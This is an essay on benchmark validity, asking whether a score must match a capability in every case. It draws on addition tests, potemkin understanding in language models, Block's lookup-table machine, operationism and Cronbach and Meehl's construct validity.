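# Whether a benchmark score must hold across every case of the capability it measures

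## What it means for a score to stand for a capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. The benchmark score summarises how one system did on those tasks under stated conditions. People almost always use the score as a proxy for the system's capability, which is what it can do, as distinct from what it did on a given test.

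*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric counts answers that match the key exactly. Researchers need a proxy for a capability such as reasoning partly because they cannot observe it directly. They also cannot test a system on every input in every setting, so a benchmark offers a sample, as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes.

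Suppose a developer gives a language model 1,000 addition problems, each asking for the sum of two positive whole numbers, and sets the pass mark at 950. The model gets 980 right, and the developer claims that it can add. That claim covers far more than the 1,000 problems tested. A capability claim's task family is the set of all tasks it covers. If the family here is two-digit addition, it has 8,100 members (90 first numbers times 90 second numbers), and a tester could pose them all. If it includes numbers of up to ten digits, it has about 10<sup>20</sup> members, and 1,000 problems are a tiny fraction of them. The unqualified claim that the model can add sets no upper limit on the size of the numbers. Whether the developer may make that claim depends on how closely a score has to match a capability. The strictest answer is that the two must agree in every case.

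### Passing and being able

*Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) defines the extension of a general term as the class of all things the term is true of. Two terms are coextensive when they are true of exactly the same things. The pass mark turns a score of 980 into a general term, "passes the addition test", which is true of some systems and false of the rest. "Can add" is also such a term, if we ignore for now that some systems add better than others. The score matches the capability in every case when these two terms are coextensive.

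That perfect match requires passing to be both necessary for the capability, meaning that every system that can add passes, and sufficient for it, meaning that every system that passes can add. A strict definition expresses both conditions with the phrase "all and only". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of Cockneys, who by tradition are all and only those born within the sound of Bow Bells.

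The word "necessary" can mislead here, since a model does not have to pass a test to become able to add. The encyclopedia distinguishes a reason why something is so from a reason for thinking that it is so. Suppose Lambert can tell which seminars will be good and attends only those. Lambert's presence is then a reason for thinking that a seminar will be good, but it does not make the seminar good. A pass is the same kind of evidence. If all goes well, the ability explains the pass, and the tester infers the ability from the pass.

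It does not always go well, and there are four ways for a system to stand.

| | Can add | Cannot add |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes** | The score is right. | False pass: the system memorised the 1,000 answers. |
| **Fails** | False failure: the system adds correctly but writes its sums in a form the grader rejects. | The score is right. |

If passing is sufficient, the false-pass cell is empty; if passing is necessary, the false-failure cell is empty. Coextension requires both to be empty.

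Both kinds of error are plausible. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), Harding and Sharadin describe a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the correct answer without doing any addition. Memorisation is the more serious worry. De Leeuw's *Semantic Deception* (2025) notes that studies of addition in language models have supported both real generalisation and something closer to a lookup table. The grader can also misclassify a system. Bie, Dick and colleagues published the marking rules for their addition test in *AI-rithmetic* (2026). When the true sum is 1234, the rules accept "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" and reject "1 234" because of the space. The rules are reasonable for marking thousands of replies by machine, but they can count a correct sum as a failure and a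 muddled reply as a success.

### Three readings of "every case"

The demand that score and capability agree "in every case" is ambiguous, because the cases may be tasks, systems or conditions of testing.

On the task reading, a score stands for a capability only if a model that passes also succeeds on every task in the family, including the ones nobody posed. Bie and colleagues tested how far this holds for addition. They generated 100 random problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits and gave them to 2025 models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew for every model except one that could run code, and most models already made an appreciable number of errors at 20 digits. A benchmark of short sums would have missed these failures. GPT-5 also did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, rather than simply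 getting worse with length, and a tester who knew only how people add would not think to look for this pattern. The apparent cause is GPT-5's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into units for the model, which splits digits into groups of three.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, report a steeper drop in models that were near perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on but collapsed on longer ones. They connect this with "quus", an operation invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. A system that computed quus would pass any addition test that used only numbers below 57.

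How the tester picks the 1,000 problems therefore matters a good deal. Bean and colleagues point to benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so success on them would not predict success with larger numbers. Even a random choice can leave out whole kinds of problem. If a tester draws 1,000 pairs evenly from all numbers of up to ten digits, about 810 of the pairs will consist of two ten-digit numbers, and almost certainly none will contain a single-digit number. Bie and colleagues avoided this by fixing the length first and then drawing the numbers.

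On the system reading, the test must correctly sort every system that might take it. A test may do this for people and fail for machines. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a few exam questions can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a few consistent ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one good question exposes the mistake. A well-chosen set of questions rules out all the misunderstandings that people have, but not those that only a language model has. Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but when asked to produce an example of a concept they had defined correctly,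 they failed in 40% of cases. A person who could give the definition would seldom do so badly. *Position* (2025) draws the general conclusion for exams, intelligence tests and personality inventories that a model's score on a human test need not mean what the same score means for a person.

The condition reading requires a result to hold when the circumstances of testing change. Harding and Sharadin distinguish the query, which in the addition example is a pair of numbers such as (23, 34), from the background conditions, which include the wording of the prompt, the procedure for sampling an answer from the model's probabilities, and any available tools. They compare this to asking a man to tell Ming vases from forgeries, where the vases are the queries and the lighting in the room is a background condition. For addition, the most important condition is access to a calculator or to code. In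 tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost accuracy on long sums but did far better with code execution, because it usually wrote a short program to do the sum. Its remaining errors came from failing to use the tool or from miscopying the result.

In symbols, let P(s, c) mean that system s passes under conditions c, and let A(s) mean that s can add.

- Tasks: if P(s, c), then s answers every problem in the family correctly under c.
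- Systems: with c fixed, P(s, c) if and only if A(s), for every s.
- Conditions: with s fixed, P(s, c) if and only if A(s), for every c.

None of these readings follows from another, unless "can add" is defined as getting every sum right. A school arithmetic test may correctly separate pupils who can add from those who cannot, even though every able pupil sometimes gets a sum wrong. The test then satisfies the system reading but fails the task reading. A model with a code tool may add numbers of nearly every length correctly but become unreliable without the tool, so its score nearly holds across tasks but does not hold across conditions. If one model has learned a sound procedure and another has memorised the benchmark's 1,000 answers, the score reliably predicts the first model's performance on every other sum, but the second model also passes without being able to add.

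### Accidental and lawful matches

Suppose that forty models have taken the addition test, and the ones that passed are exactly the ones that can add. It does not follow that the same would be true of the next forty.

In Quine's example, the terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are perhaps true of exactly the same animals, but they differ in meaning. Their agreement rests on what Quine calls "accidental matters of fact", since nothing in the idea of a heart requires a kidney. *Coextension and identity* compares this pair with "triangular" and "trilateral", which must apply to the same figures because every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles. An intermediate kind of match is guaranteed by the laws of nature but not by logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* illustrates it with two similar generalisations, that all gold spheres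 are less than a mile in diameter and that all uranium spheres are. The statement about gold is true only because nobody has made, or is likely to make, a gold sphere that large. The statement about uranium is arguably a law, because so much uranium would set off a chain reaction before anyone finished building the sphere.

A match between score and capability is clearly not like the triangle's, but the forty models don't show whether it is like the gold or the uranium. An accidental match and a lawful one look the same in the cases already observed and differ in cases that have not come up. There is good reason to suspect an accident, because the forty models may resemble one another in training and design, and perhaps none of them had seen the test questions. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, a high score is evidence of broader ability only if the model has not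 trained on the benchmark's data and has learned the concepts behind the benchmark. The test itself can't guarantee either condition. If the answers leak onto the web and the forty-first model trains on them, the match breaks, even though the questions and marking haven't changed. Harding and Sharadin's vase expert could be in the same position. If the forgeries in the collection happen to be the most worn pieces, someone who sorts vases by wear will score perfectly until a well-kept forgery arrives.

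To call the match between score and capability lawful, a tester needs some explanation of why passing and being able go together. Bie and colleagues supply part of an explanation. Many of the errors they found occur at "close carries", columns of a long addition whose digits total 9 or 10, where the model carries a one that it should not or fails to carry one that it should. They propose that a model errs at each close carry independently with probability p, so that it gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. About a fifth of columns are close carries. If p is 1%, a model gets a typical five-digit sum, with one close carry, right 99% of the time, and a typical 75-digit sum, with fifteen, right about 86% of the time. With a regularity like this, a tester can predict accuracy on sums that nobody has posed, which a count of passes alone does not allow. The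 law is only partial, since it fits some models well and others more roughly, and most of the mistakes of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were of another type, in which the model in effect shifts one number sideways before adding. Under the formula, accuracy also falls gradually as close carries increase, with no cutoff between systems that can add and systems that cannot.

### Construct validity and the positions in dispute

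Psychologists faced the same difficulty long before language models existed, with traits such as personality that nobody can check directly. A trait is any lasting attribute of a person or system that a test aims to measure, and a capability is one kind. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a score supports claims about the unobserved trait. Unlike coextension, construct validity is a matter of degree. Addition is an easy case because everyone agrees on what a correct sum is. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that for most capabilities that interest AI researchers, a tester also needs a theory of what the capability is and how it relates to others. Such theories are often missing. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.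 They also found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

Researchers disagree about how closely a score must match a capability. The strict view is that the two must match in every case, and *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) comes close to this view by rejecting any benchmark that a system can pass without the target mechanism. Some measurement theorists require instead that the score relate to other measures in the right way, and some that the trait being measured cause the score. Others require only that the score support the specific claim based on it. Those who regard a capability as a disposition, a property defined by what a thing would do under given conditions, want a map of how success varies with the conditions. These positions differ on what a finite test can establish, what a single success or failure shows, and what it means for a score to match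 a capability that comes in degrees or depends on context.

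## The strict view that no case may separate score from capability

The strict view is most plausible where a capability consists of following a rule. Addition gives a sum for every pair of whole numbers. Someone who computes quus, a function that agrees with addition on small numbers, is following a different rule. Concepts work in much the same way. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will agree with everyone else about most poems, since most poems are not haiku by any definition, but still does not know what a haiku is. On the strict view, one wrong case shows that a system has not grasped the concept, and a benchmark that such a system can pass does not measure whether a system has grasped it.

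A practical argument also supports the strict view. According to *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), people have a concept of understanding because it picks out those they can rely on and learn from. A passenger, for example, wants to know whether the pilot can fly the plane. Brittle performance counts against understanding because people can't rely on it. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient. Even if the model scored 95% on a diagnosis benchmark, the doctor cannot tell whether this patient is among the 5% of cases it gets wrong. The model's record on similar patients doesn't help, because which patients are similar depends on the disease, which the doctor doesn't yet know. If passing the benchmark guaranteed the right answer in every case, the doctor could trust the model.

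### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis and colleagues give the strict view a mathematical form. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, which for "haiku" includes possible definitions and possible poems. An interpretation of the concept is a function f: X → {0, 1}, where f(x) = 1 marks x as a valid use of the concept and f(x) = 0 marks it as invalid. Exactly one interpretation, f\*, is correct. F<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that people can have, and F<sub>l</sub> is the set that language models can have. A person or model understands the concept if and only if their interpretation agrees with f\* on every string in X.

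No examiner can check every string. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings that makes checking them all unnecessary for people:

If f is in F<sub>h</sub>, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

Suppose that people misunderstand "haiku" in only two ways, and models misunderstand it in two different ways. The three columns of this table are poems, labelled by the number of syllables in each line.

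| Interpretation | 5-7-5 | 5-8-5 | 7-5-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (f\*): lines of 5, 7 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Human error: lines of 5, 8 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Human error: any three lines | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model error: three lines, the first and last of 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model error: three lines with 17 syllables in all | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone by itself. People who make either error accept it, and people with the correct interpretation reject it, so a person who rejects it must understand the concept. This one question is enough because F<sub>h</sub> is small. A model that only checks for a total of 17 syllables also rejects the poem and passes the test, but it then accepts the 7-5-5 poem as a haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. A model has it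 when f agrees with f\* on all of S but f ≠ f\*, and each string the model gets wrong is a potemkin.

Their formal result is that keystones are valid tests for language models if F<sub>l</sub> = F<sub>h</sub>. In the surrounding prose they go further and write that benchmarks are valid *only* if models misunderstand concepts in the ways that people do. That is too strong, as the table shows. Suppose the only wrong interpretation a model could have were the one about the first and last lines. No person makes that mistake, so F<sub>l</sub> would differ from F<sub>h</sub>, and yet the 5-8-5 poem would still catch every model that misunderstood. The test needs only this:

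If f is in F<sub>l</sub>, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

Models may therefore misunderstand a concept in ways no person ever has, as long as every misunderstanding produces a wrong answer somewhere in S. Nobody can make models err as people do, but a tester can work toward this weaker condition by learning how models err and adding questions that expose those errors, such as sums with many close carries.

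Even the weaker condition is impractical if F<sub>l</sub> covers every *possible* language model, as Mancoridis and colleagues define it. For almost any string outside S, someone could presumably train a model that is wrong on that string and right on all others, so no set much smaller than X would satisfy the condition. The condition is useful only for models a tester is likely to encounter, and whether any finite test can satisfy it even for those models is a separate question.

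### Defining a concept and using it

To find out whether real models have potemkin understanding, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They reasoned that a person who can define a Shakespearean sonnet can also recognise one. The concepts were 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, wrote 224 definitions, nearly all of them correct. The researchers then gave each model three kinds of task on every concept it had defined correctly.

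| Task | What the model had to do | Reported failure rate | Answers actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Say whether an example is an instance of the concept | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generation | Produce an instance that meets set constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | Change an example so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance | 0.40 | 40% |

The last two columns differ for classification because a model can get half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore doubled the classification error rate, so that 0 means perfect performance and 1 means no better than guessing. They didn't double the rates for generation and editing, because guessing doesn't produce a valid sonnet. The doubling makes classification look like the models' worst task, although they made the fewest errors on it. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding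 paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the doubling inflates the numbers, but mistakenly halves all three columns to undo it. This puts the failure rates for generation and editing at 20%, half their true value.

The results count against using definitions as a test, since models could define a concept correctly and still fail tasks that used it. It is harder to say how much of the failure came from misunderstanding, because the tasks had other requirements too. For some game-theory concepts, the model had to build a table of payoffs in which no number appeared twice. A model that produced a Nash equilibrium (a set of choices that no player would gain by changing alone) but repeated a number would have broken an instruction without misunderstanding equilibrium. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, but only 18% and 27%, respectively,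 of those on psychological biases, which had different kinds of constraints.

The classification results have a similar problem with f\*. Whether a strategy is dominant can be proved mathematically, but the correct answers for the biases came from a majority vote of three psychologists, who read each post from a Reddit forum called "AmIOverreacting" and judged whether its writer showed, say, naive cynicism. DeepSeek-R1 got about 9% of the game-theory classifications wrong and about 41% of those on biases. Some of that difference may come from real misunderstanding, but some may be the kind of disagreement psychologists have with one another. The strict view assumes a single correct interpretation, which a concept like naive cynicism may not have.

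Another objection is that a definition is a weak keystone. Few teachers would credit a pupil with understanding the quadratic formula just for reciting it. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this and simulated longer keystones, which required some correct classifications as well as the definition. The models that passed did only modestly better on ten further questions. This is useful evidence that the problem goes beyond reciting definitions, but a few correct yes-or-no answers don't rule out guessing, because a guesser gets three in a row right one time in eight.

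### Letting a model mark its own answers

Mancoridis and colleagues' second procedure needs no human markers. It starts with a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. If the model answers correctly, it writes five more questions about the same concept and answers them. It then marks each answer in a separate query, without being told whose answer it is. To catch a model that approves of everything, the procedure also has it add a subtle error to each answer and mark the altered version. Each verdict that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin. The average rate was 0.62, again doubled, so about 31% of the verdicts were potemkins.

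Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this figure is a lower bound on the true rate. If the model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection was wrong, and a system with f = f\* would have made neither error. If the model approves a wrong answer, the procedure misses the error, so the true rate can only be higher.

The argument establishes a lower bound on how often the model makes at least one mistake somewhere in the procedure, but not on how often its answers are wrong, which is what most users of a benchmark care about. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly and misjudges 15% of answers, independently of whether they are right. It will disagree with itself on 18.5% of questions (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85), nearly four times its 5% rate of wrong answers. In the paper's own illustration, Claude misjudged a correct answer. It wrote a question in which "my dad's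 grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers", answered that the two speakers were third cousins, and then disagreed with that answer. The answer was right because a parent's grandfather is one's great-grandfather, and the great-grandchildren of brothers are third cousins.

A model can also wrongly reject an answer without misunderstanding the concept. The marking prompt allowed the model to accept an answer only if it was "completely correct", reasoning included, which encourages a model to look for faults. Newer models seem inclined to do so anyway. For *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software terms, made a subtly false version of each, and asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were correct. The models caught false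 definitions much more reliably than they accepted true ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Most of the models looked for reasons to reject a definition or even made them up. Opus 4.6 was an exception, and often accepted a definition despite noticing a problem. A model that tends to reject answers would get a high potemkin rate even if it understood every concept.

Another reason to doubt that self-marking measures a single thing called misunderstanding is that two tests of whether a model agrees with itself rank Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 in opposite orders. In one, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models for examples and non-examples of each concept and then asked whether each one was an example. Claude 3.5 contradicted itself on about 30% of these and Gemini 2.0 on about 5%. In the MMLU procedure, the rates were 18% for Claude 3.5 and 43% for Gemini 2.0.

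### Newer models

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far stronger. Tests of related abilities suggest that the gap between knowing and using has narrowed but not closed. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models recognise acceptable answers to a problem with how well they list them. On one class of problems, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 recognised acceptable answers 93% to 96% of the time. GPT-5.1 did 26 points worse at listing them, and Opus 4.8 only 8 points worse. Both still had a large gap on problems involving code. These results were measured with reasoning switched off, so they probably understate what the models can do in ordinary use.

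*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) reports the nearest thing to a potemkin in a current model. Models had to work out the laws of invented worlds and then apply them. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in three of five trials. In the other two, it stated a rule correctly but dropped or distorted it when rewriting the rules for use. Five trials are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the pattern still occurs.

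Changing the prompt sometimes recovers part of the missing performance. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports on stories in which a model must identify what a character knows and then predict or judge the character's behavior. A Llama model identified the mental state 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. The gap ranged from 21 to 72 points across the models tested, and interventions closed part of it. It is hard to argue that a system never had a concept if it can use that concept after a little prompting.

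### People make slips as well

Under the strict definition, a model that gets a million haiku right and one wrong has potemkin understanding, and so does anyone who has ever miscounted a haiku's syllables. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes. They support this with examples picked to illustrate such mistakes, but they did not give the tasks to a group of people, so the human failure rate is unknown. The LessWrong post points out that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that other people can give examples of a concept without being able to define it. Even so, its author doubts that people would fail 20% to 30% of the time.

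An afternoon of testing could supply the missing human baseline, but the difficulty with f is more serious. If f records the answers that someone actually gives, then nobody has f\* for any fairly complex concept. People can slip almost anywhere, so F<sub>h</sub> would also be enormous, and no short exam would be a keystone even for people. The framework works for people only if f records what they take the concept to be, with the slips removed. But then a tester must also remove the slips from a model's answers before concluding that f ≠ f\*, and the framework gives no method for telling a slip from a misunderstanding.

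It is unclear whether a language model has a single f. When asked what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when given a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft", and when asked whether those words rhyme, it said they do not. It treated the line as valid when writing it and invalid when judging it, so f(x) would have to be both 1 and 0. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the model's understanding is an illusion. Queloz and Beckmann think it is more accurate to call the understanding uneven. On their account, a language model contains many mechanisms that work in parallel and sometimes compete, and the ones that explain a rhyme scheme need not be the ones that write the verse. The behaviour alone cannot show whether GPT-4o lacked a mechanism for producing rhymes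 or had one that something else overrode.

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained a small model on taxi routes in Manhattan. It nearly always produced legal turns, but its occasional errors implied streets that could not exist, and it did badly when the researchers forced detours. They concluded that it had not come close to recovering the city's real street map. In 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found a faithful map in the model's internal activity. They traced the fault to the mechanism that tracked the taxi's position on the map, which became unreliable on detours and on trips twice as long as those in training.

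The best reply open to the strict view is that a passenger in that taxi gets lost either way. This justifies the strict view as a demand for reliability. However, one wrong case does not show that the system never grasped the rule, because a system can have a correct map and still misread its own position. The 40% failure rates are still too high to put down to occasional slips, but one can say so without requiring f = f\*.

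### A machine that is right every time

The opposite objection is that even a perfect match would not be enough. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that works entirely from look-up tables. As Chen, Grimm and colleagues recount in *Machine understanding* (2026), Block suggested that such a machine might mimic intelligence without any understanding. A version for addition would store the sum of each of the roughly 10<sup>20</sup> pairs of numbers of up to ten digits, then answer each problem by finding the pair and printing the stored sum. It would agree with f\* on every problem in the family, so no selection of those problems could distinguish it from a system that works the sums out. Many people would still hesitate to say that it understands addition.

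Whether they are right to hesitate depends on what understanding is. Chen and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. On what they call an ability-based account, understanding is performance, so LOOK-UP seems to understand better. On a model-based account, understanding is having the right internal representations or procedures, so EQUATION understands better because it captures how distance depends on time. On this second account, a benchmark score can only be indirect evidence of understanding.

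The ability-based account has a good answer to LOOK-UP. If we ask about a time that is not in the table, EQUATION gives a sensible prediction and LOOK-UP gives none, so their performance differs. This answer fails against Block's machine, because its table is complete. Someone who holds the ability-based account must say instead that the machine has the ability. That is defensible, because a method that is right in every case is an ability, however dull the method. A machine that returns the right sum for every pair of numbers of up to ten digits can add such numbers. The sense that something is missing comes from a different question, about how the machine gets its answers, which tends to come up when we ask whether the machine "understands" addition but not when we ask whether it "can add".

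The reply is convincing as long as the claim covers only what is in the table. It does not support the claim that the machine could add eleven-digit numbers or explain why carrying works, and people who say that a system understands addition usually mean to include abilities like these. This is an objection to extending the claim beyond the cases in which score and capability match. It does not show that the claimed capability would be missing if they matched in every case.

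Block's machine is also a poor guide to real systems. Its table would fill roughly 400 exabytes, about 200 million times the space that a trillion-parameter model needs at two bytes per parameter. A program small enough to build that gets all 10<sup>20</sup> sums right has to exploit the regularities of addition, so it is hardly a table. Real models can memorise the few thousand items in a benchmark, but a model that does this can pass the test without being right in every case.

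### Telling a capability from its imitation

*The Evaluation Trap* builds the suspicion behind Block's example into a standard for benchmarks. It rejects benchmarks that a system can pass without the target mechanism, as well as those that cannot single out a system that has it. This is close to requiring that a pass be both sufficient and necessary, but for the mechanism rather than the capability. Block's machine would fail because of how it is designed, however many sums it got right.

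*The Evaluation Trap* applies the standard to a 2026 proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for "autonomous learning", in which a system would keep learning from its surroundings without people running its training. They suggest comparing how many attempts a system and a person need to learn a new task, and counting the hours of speech a system needs to reach a child's level of language. The paper objects that both tests record only the outcome. A system that learned as fast as a person by some brute-force method, without responding to its surroundings, would score just as well. The paper suggests interfering with the feedback the system gets from its environment and measuring whether its learning changes. Only a system that depends on the feedback should learn worse. This is a sensible experiment, but an ordinary benchmark score does not include one like it.

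It is hard to decide which mechanism to look for. Queloz and Beckmann describe what happens inside a Claude model when it adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is near 92, another computes that the last digit is 5, and combining them gives 95. When asked for its method, the model outputs a description of carrying the one, as a school pupil would. If carrying is the target mechanism, the model lacks it, so a benchmark it passes is defective even though its sum is correct. There may also be no single mechanism to find. In GPT-2, twenty searches for the circuit behind a single task found several with little overlap, each able to do the task without the others.

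Accepting any sound mechanism requires a standard for soundness. Queloz and Beckmann's definition requires both a non-accidental correspondence with the structure of the subject and reliable results across a stated range of cases, so it depends partly on performance. *The Evaluation Trap* also gives performance a role, since it says its approach should be abandoned if standard benchmarks predict behaviour in genuinely new conditions at least as well as tests of mechanism do. The paper offers one worked audit and no experiment, so that comparison still has to be made.

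## Construct validity through relations or causes

*The Evaluation Trap* tells testers to look for the mechanism that produced a score. In the 1930s, many American psychologists instead wanted to define traits entirely by tests. They took this idea, known as operationism or operationalism, from the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman. He had reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, and because every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, he had to devise new ones to measure them. In 1927 he concluded that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009).

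### When the test defines the trait

An operationist about addition would hold that "can add" means "gets at least 950 of these 1,000 problems right under these marking rules". Score and capability then match in every case, but the match is worthless, because even a model that has memorised the 1,000 answers can add by definition. As the philosopher Donald Gillies observed, there is no point in asking whether a test is valid if the test defines the trait.

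Operationism also produces a new concept for every test. Bridgman accepted that measuring length with a ruler and measuring it with light signals give two concepts, which strictly need two names. He let physicists keep a single name where the two methods agreed, but only as a convenience. By the same reasoning, a test with a new set of 1,000 sums measures a different capability from the old test, and so does the old test once someone corrects the grader to accept "1 234". Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, objected that concepts would multiply without end, whereas science aims for a simple and unified account. The practical problem is just as serious, because people who use a model want to know how it does on their own sums, which are not on the test.

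Psychologists faced a similar problem in defining hunger. Edward Tolman, who studied rats, treated it as the time since an animal last ate. This is sensible for experiments, but *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) pointed out that it ignores how much energy the animal has used. If two rats last ate at the same time, anyone who thinks of hunger as a bodily need will expect the one that has been running to be hungrier than the one that has been asleep. By the 1950s, even psychologists sympathetic to operationism used such definitions as provisional tools that did not capture a term's full meaning.

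The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had already looked for a looser connection between a term and its test. In *Testability and Meaning* (1936), he considered the term "soluble in water". The obvious definition, that a thing is soluble if it dissolves whenever someone puts it in water, also covers a wooden match that burned up yesterday without ever getting wet. The match never went into water, so it never failed to dissolve there, and by the rules of logic that is enough to satisfy the definition. In the same way, "passes whenever it takes the addition test" is true of any model that its developer deleted before testing it, and of anything else that never takes the test.

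Carnap replaced the definition with what he called a reduction sentence:

If someone tests x, then x has the trait exactly when x responds.

This leaves open whether the match was soluble, since nobody tested it. Further laws can settle some untested cases. If two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble, the burnt match was insoluble, because other pieces of wood are. Similarly, a tester could adopt the law that two copies of a model with the same weights and settings either both can add or both cannot. One copy's result would then apply to all the others. Whether a model with different weights can add would remain undecided until someone tested it or found a law connecting it to models already tested.

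For systems that do take the test, a reduction sentence still makes the match perfect by convention. Once there is a second test of the same trait, observation can show that the two reduction sentences aren't both true. Physicists can measure an electric current by the heat it produces, by the swing of a magnetic needle, or by the silver it separates from a solution. Any one of these could define "current", and no observation could show that definition to be wrong. Together they imply that a certain swing of the needle goes with a certain quantity of silver, which might have turned out false. Suppose a tester adopts one reduction sentence for bare sums and another for word problems. If both are true, every model that takes both tests either passes both or fails both. If even one model passes only the bare sums, the tester must give up one of the tests or accept that each shows the ability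 imperfectly.

### A trait's place in a network

Cronbach and Meehl accepted imperfect tests. In the early 1950s they had served on an American Psychological Association committee that worked out what publishers should investigate before selling a test. For many traits, the committee found no criterion good enough to check a test against. Psychiatrists' ratings of a patient's rigidity, for example, may be no more accurate than the rigidity test they are supposed to validate.

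Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a trait gets its meaning from a nomological network, a system of laws that connect it with other traits and with things people can observe. The laws may be statistical, and some may connect only unobservable traits, but at least some must involve observations. On this view, two different procedures can measure the same thing. Physicists use different methods to measure the sun and a gas in a laboratory, but they call both results temperature because one theory covers both, whereas Bridgman would have needed two concepts.

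Cronbach and Meehl's main example is a test, X, that is supposed to measure proneness to anxiety. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation.) But X might measure academic ambition instead, since ambitious students would also sweat at that news. Cronbach and Meehl therefore imagine further results. X correlates 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers, 0.55 with how badly they think while receiving painful shocks, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, though it probably would correlate with them if it measured ambition. Together, these results make the anxiety interpretation much more plausible, even though none of the correlations is close to 1.

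A very close match with something observable can count against a test. Churchgoers should score higher than other people on a test of attitudes toward the church, but the two groups should overlap, since some people attend without enthusiasm. If the test separated them perfectly, it would seem to measure attendance. Cronbach and Meehl would also suspect any item on a children's intelligence test that correlated 0.95 with age. These examples show why a tester can't establish a match with an unobservable trait by finding a near-perfect match with something observable. They don't directly contradict the strict view, because age and attendance are not the traits in question.

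The network can also put rough limits on how much of a score reflects the trait. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge. Then, leaving random error aside, at least 16% of the variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a practical puzzle that takes some creativity, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 36%, so that share would lie between 36% and 84%. Cronbach and Meehl regard such a range as more useful than a verdict that the test "is valid".

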